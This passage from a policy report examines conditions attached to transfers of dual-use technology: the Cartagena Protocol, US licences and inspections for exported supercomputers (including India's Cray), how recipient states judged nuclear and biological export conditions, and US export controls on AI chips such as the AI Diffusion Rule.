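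The complaint about delay is harder to test. If authorities had a large backlog of applications, many more members would probably have received notifications than had decided on them, but the 2020 figures were 19 and 15. This suggests that a shortage of applications explains more than a backlog does. The evidence is weak because it counts countries rather than applications. It also leaves out companies that never applied because they saw no working authority to apply to, and these may well account for most of the delay.

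The Protocol is not responsible for every delay in its member states. Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, soon after a French team reported tumours in rats fed on modified maize. The journal retracted the paper a year later, but Kenya kept the ban until October 2022. The Protocol did not require the ban, and Article 12 would have let the government reconsider it as soon as the paper was retracted. Kenya already had a biosafety law and an authority to apply it, so the obstacle was political.

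Nigeria, by contrast, passed a law in 2015 creating a biosafety regulator, which in 2019 approved an insect-resistant cowpea that Nigerian scientists had helped to develop. Having a competent regulator may help a country approve crops sooner, though one case is not enough to prove it.

Defenders of the Protocol reply, correctly, that importing states gained a real power to decide. States could already ban a seed, but the Protocol requires exporters to ask first and provide information, lets importing states make them pay for the risk assessment, and gives those states some legal protection if they act before the science is settled. Each of these matters most to a small country dealing with a large seed company.

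This power is also easier to use for refusing imports than for approving them. A government needs almost no capacity to keep modified seed out, because leaving a request unanswered is enough to block it. Approving the seed responsibly takes scientists who can question the company's data and inspectors who can check that farmers follow the conditions. The shortage of help has therefore most hurt the governments that wanted to use the technology safely.

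## How were conditions attached to exported supercomputers?

The United States attached conditions to supercomputer exports through licences. Buyers had to say who would use the machine and for what, keep it secure, and often let American officials visit. India accepted such terms in 1987 to get a Cray computer for forecasting the monsoon. Engineers who later wanted to use it for missile work could not get access.

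The system worked less well elsewhere. Ordinary computers kept reaching the speeds that the rules treated as dangerous. Congress ordered visits to exported machines, but officials completed them for only about a quarter of one year's exports.

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for AI chips, because the same machine can do both harmless and dangerous work. A computer that predicts rain can also simulate the shock wave that detonates a nuclear warhead.

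### How an export licence works

A government first publishes a control list of the goods it wants to restrict. The American list included a speed threshold for computers, which in the 1990s was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The licence requirement for a listed computer depends on its destination. In January 1996 the United States sorted all countries into four tiers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Close allies were in Tier 1 and embargoed states in Tier 4. Most disputes concerned Tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

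A licence requirement can also depend on how a computer will be used, and is then called an end-use control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance*, from about 2004, told exporters to apply for a licence for a computer of any speed if they had reason to know that it would serve work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The exporter's application named the buyer, the purpose and anyone who would log in from another site. The buyer signed a statement about its plans for the computer, and for sales to China the Bureau also wanted a certificate from the Chinese trade ministry. Several government departments reviewed the file and could refuse the licence or approve it with conditions. Officials could visit the machine after delivery.

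Breaking the rules can lead to fines, prison or a ban on exporting. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Such penalties fall mostly on the seller, because an American court has little power over a foreign laboratory, so the main threat to a buyer is being refused future sales.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

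As with nuclear goods, exporting countries coordinate their control lists so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply order from another. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), where any member could block another's sale of a listed item to a communist country.

CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. As Wasil and colleagues describe, its members meet every year in Vienna and agree by consensus on one list of arms and another of dual-use goods. They also tell each other about certain sales and refusals. The arrangement has no inspectors or means of enforcement. Each government decides its own licences, so one member can approve the sale of a listed computer to a buyer that another member has refused.

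Because decisions require consensus, one government can also block updates to the lists. Russia has done this since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and other members have responded by adopting their own controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion.

### The Cray that India bought

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, which its harvests depend on. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers needed more than 150 hours, so more than half of that period would have passed before the forecast was ready.

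American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the machine to design nuclear weapons. They first asked that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. The United States had also agreed on ground rules with Japan, whose companies wanted the same contract, but soon complained that the Japanese were not following the rules.

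In March 1987, President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards negotiated the previous December were a satisfactory basis for the sale (National Security Archive, 1987). But the United States would not sell the two-processor Cray XMP-24 that India wanted, and offered the single-processor XMP-14 instead.

An Indian minister defended the smaller machine in a written parliamentary answer, the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), saying that it met India's needs and had the same processor and technology as the larger model. If so, the substitution only limited how much India could compute and did nothing to keep the design from Soviet engineers.

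In October 1987, the two governments signed one agreement covering this sale and another setting guidelines for future computer exports. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the sale at $20 million. India signed the purchase contract with Cray in May 1988. According to the weather centre, NCMRWF, the machine was dedicated on 25 March 1989, about four years after India first sought one.

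The governments said little about the terms. In the Rajya Sabha's *XMP-14 Super Computer* (1988), the same minister confirmed only that the conditions concerned "the security and end-use" of the machine. Later accounts give more detail about who could use the computer, what they could use it for, and who guarded it.

Clark (2021), who ran Cray's British engineering support, recalls in the memoir *Cray Customer Service* that export licences often allowed only certain groups to use a system. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a *Times of India* report that the limits in Delhi kept scientists from using the computer for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Reagan's letter had offered Gandhi American technology for that same aircraft, so the United States was restricting the computer's use even for a project it supported.

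*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States barred the use of the Cray for space and nuclear research. It describes forbidden fields of work, not a list of approved programs.

The accounts differ on who guarded the computer. Clark writes that the licence required physical security and that the weather centre chose to pay for a platoon of soldiers, in addition to the usual electronic locks. Martin and Raghuram write that the machine was under "direct us security till 1994". Clark helped to plan the installation and had his photograph taken with the soldiers, so they were certainly there. Americans may also have supervised the computer room, although that seems inconsistent with the concession of 1986.

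Cray kept engineers, a complete set of spare parts and a repair bench on site to support its XMP computers. The engineers were well placed to notice unusual use, whether or not anyone had asked them to report it. A buyer that quarrelled with the United States could also expect its computer to break down before long and go unrepaired.

The conditions lasted until the machine was scrapped. Clark recalls that American licence rules prevented resale by requiring Cray to destroy any computer it removed from a site unless a museum took it.

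### Security plans for other buyers

The United States later standardised such terms in security safeguard plans. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, about 90% of licences for Tier 3 countries came with a standard plan, which the user signed.

Military users, universities and users of especially fast machines usually also needed their own government to certify the plan. The user signed it and took it to the responsible agency in its own country, which certified it and passed it to the American embassy. The exporter could advise on each step but was not allowed to handle the document. This made it harder for an exporter to fake a user's promises, and it put the user's government on record as having certified the plan.

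Remote users received special attention because guards at the computer's site cannot stop them from logging in. If they could run any program they liked, each of their sites might need its own addendum to the plan, but one plan was enough if they could run only particular business software. The exporter also had to apply for the combined performance of the new machine and the buyer's existing system. For example, adding 140,000 MTOPS to a system rated at 69,000 required an application for 209,000.

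Remote access was a difficult issue when Cray wanted to sell a computer to a network linking Israel's leading universities. Several of these universities were known to be working on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, according to *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear arms. Five federal agencies argued for months before the National Security Council approved the sale.

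In another Israeli case, reviewers rejected a Cray because it was going to a secret site that American staff could not enter. The U.S. government then raised the threshold for supercomputers to 7,000 MTOPS. As the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* explains, the Cray no longer counted as a supercomputer, so it needed no security plan, and the sale went ahead even though the site was still closed to Americans.

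Security plans remain in American law. The export rules in force in August 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still require safeguards for high-performance computers.

### Why the thresholds kept rising

A condition that applies above a fixed speed covers more ordinary computers as technology improves, so the government raised the threshold. The table shows the main steps for Tier 3 countries.

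| Date | Threshold | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | A licence |
| November 1997 | 2,000 MTOPS for all users | Advance notice to the government |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users | A licence |
| December 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS for all users | A licence |

For military users, the licence threshold rose 95-fold in less than eight years. The only tightening came in 1997, when Congress required exporters to notify the government before shipping machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to buyers they claimed were civilian. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* explains that exporters had previously been able to ship these machines without a licence by claiming a civilian buyer and use.

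That lower limit soon covered ordinary equipment. In a 1999 review posted on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, the government expected companies to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS within about a year. It also reported that security agencies could not find a definite line between dangerous and harmless levels of computing power. Without one, officials based thresholds largely on what buyers could already get elsewhere.

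GAO thought the government had not done enough work to justify relaxing the controls. The 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), *Building on the Basics*. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that exports of these computers could no longer be controlled. The government had also not worked out what computer speeds particular countries needed for military purposes, except for nuclear weapons. GAO also found the president's justification for the next relaxation, in 1999, incomplete.

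MTOPS then stopped working as a measure because it gave a large cluster of cheap processors a similar score to a specially built Cray, although the Cray was better at many demanding scientific problems. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it. The new formula takes a machine's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, and multiplies it by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 if it does not. The government raised the threshold under this formula too, including in 2016.

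### What visits could show

The 1997 law also ordered the Commerce Department to visit every high-performance computer exported, with or without a licence, to a Tier 3 country after 18 November 1997.

Exporters shipped 390 such computers in the 1998 fiscal year. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that the department had completed visits to 104 of them, or 27%. All 104 were favourable, meaning an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its licence or exemption. But another check, still under way, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user in breach of the rules.

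Nearly two-thirds of the 286 computers without a completed visit were in China, and these unvisited machines in China made up almost half of the year's exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that China did not allow visits until it reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in June 1998, and that some later shipments did not meet the terms of that understanding. GAO added in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) that the department had not visited machines sent to China before June 1998 and thought it futile to ask.

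Congress had given American officials a duty they could carry out only with other governments' consent. Congress could have made that consent a condition of export, but by then the computers had already been shipped.

GAO testified that the visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but, as officials usually carried them out, did not verify what the computers were used for. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but simulating a warhead does not visibly change a computer. They might learn more from usage logs, but the computer's owner keeps them. In 2004 GAO again concluded that visits gave only "limited assurance" that buyers were using dual-use goods properly.

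In Delhi, by contrast, somebody controlled access every day, which is probably why the conditions there prevented a forbidden use. But daily control costs far more than an occasional visit and would have been impractical for hundreds of machines a year.

### India builds its own

India started developing supercomputers while it was still trying to buy them. In 1988, the year it signed the Cray contract, the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune. Auerbach reports that India was tired of licensing battles in Washington and gave the project $10 million, about the price of a basic Cray.

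The result, called PARAM, linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. By 1993 the latest model, which cost $350,000, was 28 times as powerful, on paper, as a second Cray that India had agreed to buy. The 14 buyers of PARAM included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

PARAM was less impressive in daily use. Lokesh Bhasin, an engineer who had helped move the weather centre's programs to it, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, so he had a reason to criticise a competitor. The centre's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that PARAM had met its targets on a program written for a Cray. However, Indian laboratories' buying decisions support Bhasin's account. The country's main nuclear research centre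 had built its own supercomputer but still planned to buy a Cray for high-speed work, and the weather centre bought new Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017. GAO also reported in 1998 that India's machines were believed to be limited.

The dates only partly support the account Indians often give, and which the Deccan Herald's *Supercomputers tracing India's journey* repeats, that PARAM was the answer to an American refusal. The United States did refuse the larger Cray in 1987, but it had approved the smaller one before the Pune centre opened. The clearest failure came in December 1992, when India gave up on a $10 million computer that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, after American officials had argued for two years over how to safeguard it. PARAM had been on sale since 1991, and India's aerospace laboratory had begun its own work on supercomputers around 1986.

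The long delays therefore probably sped up PARAM by bringing money and urgency to work that Indian engineers would have done anyway. Cheap processors were making parallel computers possible in many countries, and American controls on finished supercomputers did not stop India from buying the parts.

According to Martin and Raghuram, India's nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory built supercomputers because the United States had barred the Cray in Delhi from nuclear and defence work. The weather forecasters, who could accept the conditions, remained customers. The laboratories that most worried the United States ended up with computers that carried no conditions, and India was free to sell similar ones to anyone.

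Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade policy for Cray, complained that the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, argued instead that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to get. He has a point if the aim was delay, since the laboratories had to spend years on machines that were harder to use. But controls on computing could at most delay an Indian bomb, because India's 1974 test had not needed a supercomputer.

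The United States did not keep up the refusal for long. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reports that the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore in 1996, and describes the institute as a key site for missile research. The Cray built for the institute never left the factory in Wisconsin. Its manufacturer could find no other buyer and used it to test spare parts.

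## Which conditions did recipient states regard as legitimate?

Recipient states most readily accepted conditions that they had helped to write and that also bound their neighbours. They objected most to export lists that groups of suppliers drew up without them. A state's signature is weak evidence that it thought the terms legitimate, because many governments signed terms they had called unfair in order to get the reactor or loan that came with them.

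### How to tell acceptance from a lack of choice

A state regards a condition as legitimate if it sees good reason to comply even when it could avoid doing so. Outsiders can look for indirect evidence of this belief in what a government said in negotiations, how it voted, whether it ratified and complied, and whether it later left or built a substitute.

All of this evidence needs careful interpretation. Diplomats exaggerate grievances to get better terms, and they often vote with their regional group. A government may ratify a treaty because suppliers would otherwise refuse to sell. Even developing a domestic substitute proves little if the state wanted its own industry anyway, as India did with supercomputers.

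Cases where a state had another offer are more informative. Around 1960 India invited bids for a 300-megawatt nuclear power station but would not accept safeguards on the fuel or the plutonium. According to *Pages 76-77 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), an archive's summary of a British diplomatic file, British ministers decided to insist on safeguards and pressed France to do the same. The French replied that nobody could expect them to take on the duties of the nuclear club without its privileges. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that Britain had considered letting companies bid without safeguards.

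France offered India reactors without safeguards, but in 1963 India chose partly safeguarded American reactors for its station at Tarapur. The Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* attributes the choice to a favourable loan from the US Export-Import Bank. The loan is a better explanation than a change of mind about safeguards, since only three years earlier India had told the United States that the IAEA's safeguards were discriminatory.

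The evidence that a government regards a condition as legitimate is stronger when the government accepts it without being offered anything in return, or asks others to accept it too.

### India and the IAEA Statute

Most of the states that would receive nuclear help had little part in drafting the IAEA's Statute. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, describe how eight states negotiated the first draft and twelve the second. Burma's delegate regretted that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to take part, and Indonesia's warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between haves and have-nots. (India later joined the group of twelve.)

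The other governments could comment on the drafts, but they joined the negotiations only at the final conference in 1956, which 82 states attended. They proposed most of the amendments there, and the conference adopted about half of those it voted on. Indonesia and Pakistan, for example, secured the right of the General Conference, where all members are represented, to discuss anything within the Statute's scope.

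Safeguards took up about half of the debates. The inspectors' right to enter "at all times" caused relatively little controversy, although Bechhoefer and Stein considered it unprecedented. Switzerland won two limits on this right without opposition: inspectors could question only people whose jobs involved safeguarded items, and the host state could send someone to accompany them. The Philippines proposed that a Soviet inspector and two from other leading nuclear states investigate any suspected military use, but the idea got no substantial support.

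India led the opposition, mainly over who would control the fuel. It objected to the IAEA keeping account of natural uranium and thorium, and to the agency's almost unrestricted right to decide what happened to the plutonium that power reactors make. Indian scientists planned to use that plutonium in later reactors, so an outside body that controlled it could have delayed their whole programme. India argued that the Statute would give the IAEA permanent power over the economic life of states.

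Under the compromise, the IAEA would still account for uranium and thorium. But a state could keep, under continuing safeguards, as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors it already had or was building. It could also demand the prompt return of deposited plutonium for the same purposes. Bechhoefer and Stein noted that very little plutonium would qualify with the technology of the time, so the suppliers gave up almost nothing at first. The concession still removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

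Both men had worked for the American side in the negotiations and had some reason to present the outcome as a success. The vote is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. At the twelve-nation drafting meeting earlier that year, India, Australia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had entered reservations and still voted for the whole text, according to the National Security Archive.

In March 1960 India refused to support the IAEA's first detailed safeguards system. In a note to the American government, published by the National Security Archive, India argued that the system applied only to countries that asked for aid, which were the less industrialised ones, and left developed countries free of controls. It said countries that had recently escaped colonial rule would naturally fear for their independence if foreigners inspected their power stations. India thought only the great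 powers could remove this fear, by accepting the same controls.

India asked the IAEA to drop safeguards on reactors and their parts, and on natural uranium and thorium. It pointed out that some countries were supplying large amounts of these materials to others for military purposes without restrictions. Until a system applied to every country, India would accept controls on plutonium and enriched uranium from the IAEA when the quantity exceeded a reasonable amount. It warned that onerous conditions would lead countries to develop their own uranium, even at a higher price.

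These were serious arguments, and India had made similar ones since 1956. They also suited a government that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a supplied reactor, the kind of equipment India had wanted to exempt.

### An unequal treaty that nearly every state joined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty went much further than the safeguards India had refused. Its comprehensive safeguards did not bind the five recognised nuclear powers. The Indian delegate Chagla objected to this exemption in Geneva while the treaty was still a draft. According to *Pages 175-176 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), an archive's summary of a diplomatic report, he also opposed the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions and said that most non-aligned states in the talks supported India's objections.

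Rich countries had similar worries. Some European governments feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and proposed to inspect themselves (Davenport, 2022, *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*). The United States opposed this, but in 1967 it and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. The offer answered the complaint that only their competitors' factories would be inspected, but the treaty remained unequal because their weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors.

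Recipients got two promises in return. Article IV of the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article III requires that safeguards not hamper economic or technological development.

Almost every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and no other member had left by the 2026 Review Conference. Many governments presumably joined under pressure from an ally or a supplier, but they also gained an international check on their neighbours, which no supplier could sell them.

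Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not end recipient states' complaints. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has argued for decades that suppliers impose undue restrictions on nuclear exports, in breach of Article IV. But its members have accepted a major restriction while still disputing the right of a closed group of suppliers to impose it. In 1995 the treaty's members agreed without a vote that new nuclear supplies should require comprehensive safeguards, a condition the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted three years earlier without most of them.

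Governments disagree more about the Additional Protocol. Davenport notes that several states refuse it because they think the great powers want to make access to nuclear technology too burdensome, much as developing states argued in the 1950s.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third consecutive failure. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* attributes this to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that members still expressed general support for peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards. The failure is therefore poor evidence that recipients have come to oppose inspection.

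### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil refused for more than two decades to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. Each built uranium enrichment plants that no foreign inspector could enter, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb.

After Argentina and Brazil returned to civilian rule, their presidents began to visit each other's secret nuclear plants. In 1991 the two governments renounced nuclear explosives and founded a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A further agreement brought in the IAEA and put all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards.

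Argentina and Brazil accepted the main burden of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before they joined it, in 1995 and 1998 respectively. The inspections were as broad as the ones they had rejected, but each country now had the same rights in the other's plants as it granted in its own.

Outside pressure also played a part. Both countries were short of money, and in 1990 West Germany, Brazil's main nuclear supplier, announced that it would soon require comprehensive safeguards. Even so, no supplier had demanded a joint agency, and the two governments have kept it for over thirty years.

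Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the Additional Protocol. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rules out any new restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. To protect its technology, Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels in 2004 until the IAEA agreed to an inspection method that did not reveal them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines leave room for the two countries' regional safeguards arrangement, so suppliers have to some extent accepted it as a substitute for the Protocol.

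### Biological exports and the Australia Group

Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, members promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, much as NPT members do. But the convention has no agency like the IAEA to carry out that promise.

Suppliers coordinate their export controls in the Australia Group, which began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The group's members, now more than 40, agree on lists of chemicals, germs and equipment, and each government then decides on its own licences. A vaccine maker outside the group may have to wait for a licence to import a 20-litre fermenter, because the same vessel can grow anthrax.

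Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and China have long called the Australia Group's export controls a breach of Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. They object that a few suppliers judge everyone else in private, and that a company refused a licence has no international body to appeal to. The group's members answer that Article III of the Convention forbids them to help anyone obtain biological weapons, so they have to check what they export. They add that they refuse very few applications.

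The dispute also complicated efforts to add inspections to the Convention. In negotiations that began in 1995, several developing states wanted any new protocol to limit the Australia Group's controls. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because the draft might weaken those controls and partly because it would expose company secrets without catching violators. Because a supplier ended the talks, their failure doesn't show whether recipients would have accepted inspectors.

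India had criticized the Australia Group, but it joined in January 2018, a month after joining the Wassenaar Arrangement. It hoped that membership would help it get into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which suggests that much of its complaint had been about being left out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same inspection rules to the United States and Russia as to every other member, and nearly every state has joined. But critics still object to the Australia Group's separate export controls on chemicals. Equal treatment under the treaty evidently has not persuaded them to accept a list drawn up by a group of suppliers.

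### Who wanted the Cartagena Protocol

Future importers of modified crops had much more influence over the Cartagena Protocol. Most developing countries negotiated together as the Like-Minded Group, which wanted to require importers' consent for every modified organism, including grain. Six exporters called the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) wanted to exempt grain from the consent procedure and have trade rules take precedence over the protocol. The European Union wanted strong wording on precaution.

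Talks on the biosafety protocol collapsed in Cartagena in February 1999 and succeeded in Montreal eleven months later. In the compromise, importing countries won the consent procedure for genetically modified seed but not for grain.

Ratification largely followed these interests. Of the Miami Group, only Uruguay joined in the first twenty years. Canada and Argentina signed without ratifying.

The Protocol's wide membership is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it looks, because the treaty mainly gives importing states power over exporters, and a government gives up little by accepting a right to refuse imports. Legitimacy is better judged by whether importers also carry out their own duties. By 2020, only about half of reporting members had fully done so, partly for lack of money.

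### The General Assembly votes on export controls

Since 2021 China has taken the complaint about suppliers' groups to the UN General Assembly. Its resolution urges states to promote peaceful cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", in the words of a United Nations report. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Venezuela.

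The UN General Assembly adopted the first version of *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The 78 states in favor were a clear majority of those voting yes or no, but only about 40% of the UN's 193 members. The G-77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote for a text meant to protect their access to technology.

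The sponsors included China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and help to decide what other countries may buy.

The UN General Assembly passed further versions in December 2022 and December 2024, according to its 2024 resolution of the same name. The *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the aim as advancing non-proliferation and peaceful uses together and protecting every state's right to use science peacefully.

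Western governments generally oppose the resolution. They argue that export controls implement obligations under the NPT and under Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to control exports of weapons-related materials. They also argue that controls encourage trade, because suppliers sell more when they trust the buyer's promises. They see the resolution as an attempt to weaken the suppliers' groups and to duplicate the work of bodies such as the IAEA.

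The newest version of the resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee on 31 October 2026 and the full Assembly on 4 December, both Beijing time. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reports that it calls on states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who linked the resolution to the widening gap between rich and poor countries in technologies such as artificial intelligence. He said the majority was large but gave no figures.

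The resolution is not binding, and its wording does not settle the main disagreement. A government that believes its obligations require export controls can keep them all without contradicting the text.

### Did help make inspection acceptable?

The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace*, her history of the IAEA, that the agency's two seemingly contradictory tasks, spreading nuclear technology and trying to stop nuclear weapons, supported each other. According to the Wilson Center's summary of the book, this double task was pivotal to the IAEA's legitimacy and acceptance. Davenport, who reviewed the book, describes access to technology as a necessary trade-off for control over its use.

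Many developing states suspected that inspection was a way to keep them from the benefits of nuclear energy. But for its first decade the IAEA was mainly a scientific and technical body. It hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, so governments knew it as a source of help before they had much experience of its inspections. The G-77 still presses for more technical cooperation, which suggests that its members find the help useful.

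The same dates suggest that governments may also have accepted inspection because there was so little of it. Inspection expanded greatly under the NPT after 1970, and technical cooperation can't explain why countries such as West Germany and Japan agreed to that, since they needed little help from the IAEA. Roehrlich's argument works best for poorer members, for whom a radiotherapy machine or a better crop is a visible benefit of membership.

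### Five explanations

Recipients' reactions might depend on whether they helped write the rules, whether the rules applied equally, whether they chose the project, whether the promised benefits arrived, and whether the conditions covered only the transferred item. The table compares six cases.

| Condition | Share in writing it | Equal application | Recipient's own project | Benefits arrived | Only the item | Response |
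|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA project safeguards, 1956–60 | Late for most, early for India | No | Yes | Few yet | Mostly | Statute approved; India refused the detailed system |
| NPT safeguards | Small | Only among states without nuclear weapons | Not tied to a project | Disputed | No | Nearly universal, with complaints |
| Argentine–Brazilian inspections | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, mutual trust | No | Accepted and kept |
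| Australia Group lists | None for outsiders | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Resented; India later joined |
| Cartagena import consent | Large | Yes, among members | Importer decides | In part | Yes | Widely ratified, half carried out |
| Terms for India's Cray | Some, through bargaining | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted, while India built a substitute |

Whether a condition applied only to the transferred item explains the least about whether recipients saw it as legitimate. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, while India objected to safeguards that covered little more than what the IAEA supplied. Narrow conditions appeal mainly to states that want to exempt part of their nuclear program, as India's later division of its reactors into civilian and military ones shows.

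Recipients nearly always chose the project, so it is hard to test whether choosing it made them regard the conditions as more legitimate. It may explain some of the goodwill towards IAEA technical cooperation, but that programme also has unusually light conditions.

Benefits explain why governments accepted conditions better than whether they thought them legitimate. India complied with terms it disliked in return for the loan for the Tarapur nuclear plant and the Cray supercomputer in Delhi. The Additional Protocol fits this explanation less well, because most states have ratified one even though it brings hardly any technology. Some of them wanted other benefits, such as reassuring their neighbours or keeping suppliers willing to trade.

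Unequal treatment is the most common complaint in the record, but most of the states that complained of it still joined the NPT. States seem to care more about equality with a neighboring rival than with a distant great power. Argentina, for example, could accept American nuclear weapons more easily than an uninspected nuclear plant in Brazil.

Whether recipient states had helped to write the rules best explains which conditions they regarded as legitimate in these cases. Their involvement helps to explain the unanimous vote for the IAEA Statute in 1956, the support for the Cartagena Protocol and the survival of the Argentine–Brazilian agency. Their exclusion helps to explain why they resented suppliers' lists. India's refusal in 1960 shows that helping to write the rules is not always enough. India had helped to draft the Statute, won a concession and voted in favour, but the Statute left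 the details for later, and India disliked the details that followed. Recipients probably also need a continuing say in how officials apply the rules.

Six cases are too few to separate these causes properly, because the Argentine–Brazilian agreement had nearly every advantage. The United Arab Emirates fits none of the explanations well, since it renounced enrichment on terms that were unequal and extended beyond the supplied reactors.

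## What conditions does the United States now attach to AI chips?

The conditions the United States attaches to AI chips depend mainly on who will own and use the chips. As of December 2026, American officials decide case by case whether a Chinese buyer can have H200-class chips. The government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there can import better chips without a licence. Most buyers in five other countries have needed a licence since November. Data centres in any country also need one if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

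Most of these conditions are meant to keep computing power away from rivals and their armies, while others reward allies or protect American business. None requires a buyer to test a powerful model or run it safely.

### The plan that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a single worldwide export-control system, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes it as a bargain in which countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations" would get the most advanced American models and the large groups of chips needed to train them.

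The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, were exempt from the limits. Adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips. About 120 countries in the middle tier could import chips up to a cap.

*U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the cap as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,000 chips of 16,000 TPP each. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have had its cap doubled. This was the only part of the rule that offered a state more chips in return for its own promises.

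Companies could avoid separate licences by getting their data centres approved. An approved company from an allied country could build almost anywhere, but could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company from a middle-tier country could get approval for one country at a time. Operators had to meet baseline security standards. The weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had to stay in facilities that met those standards.

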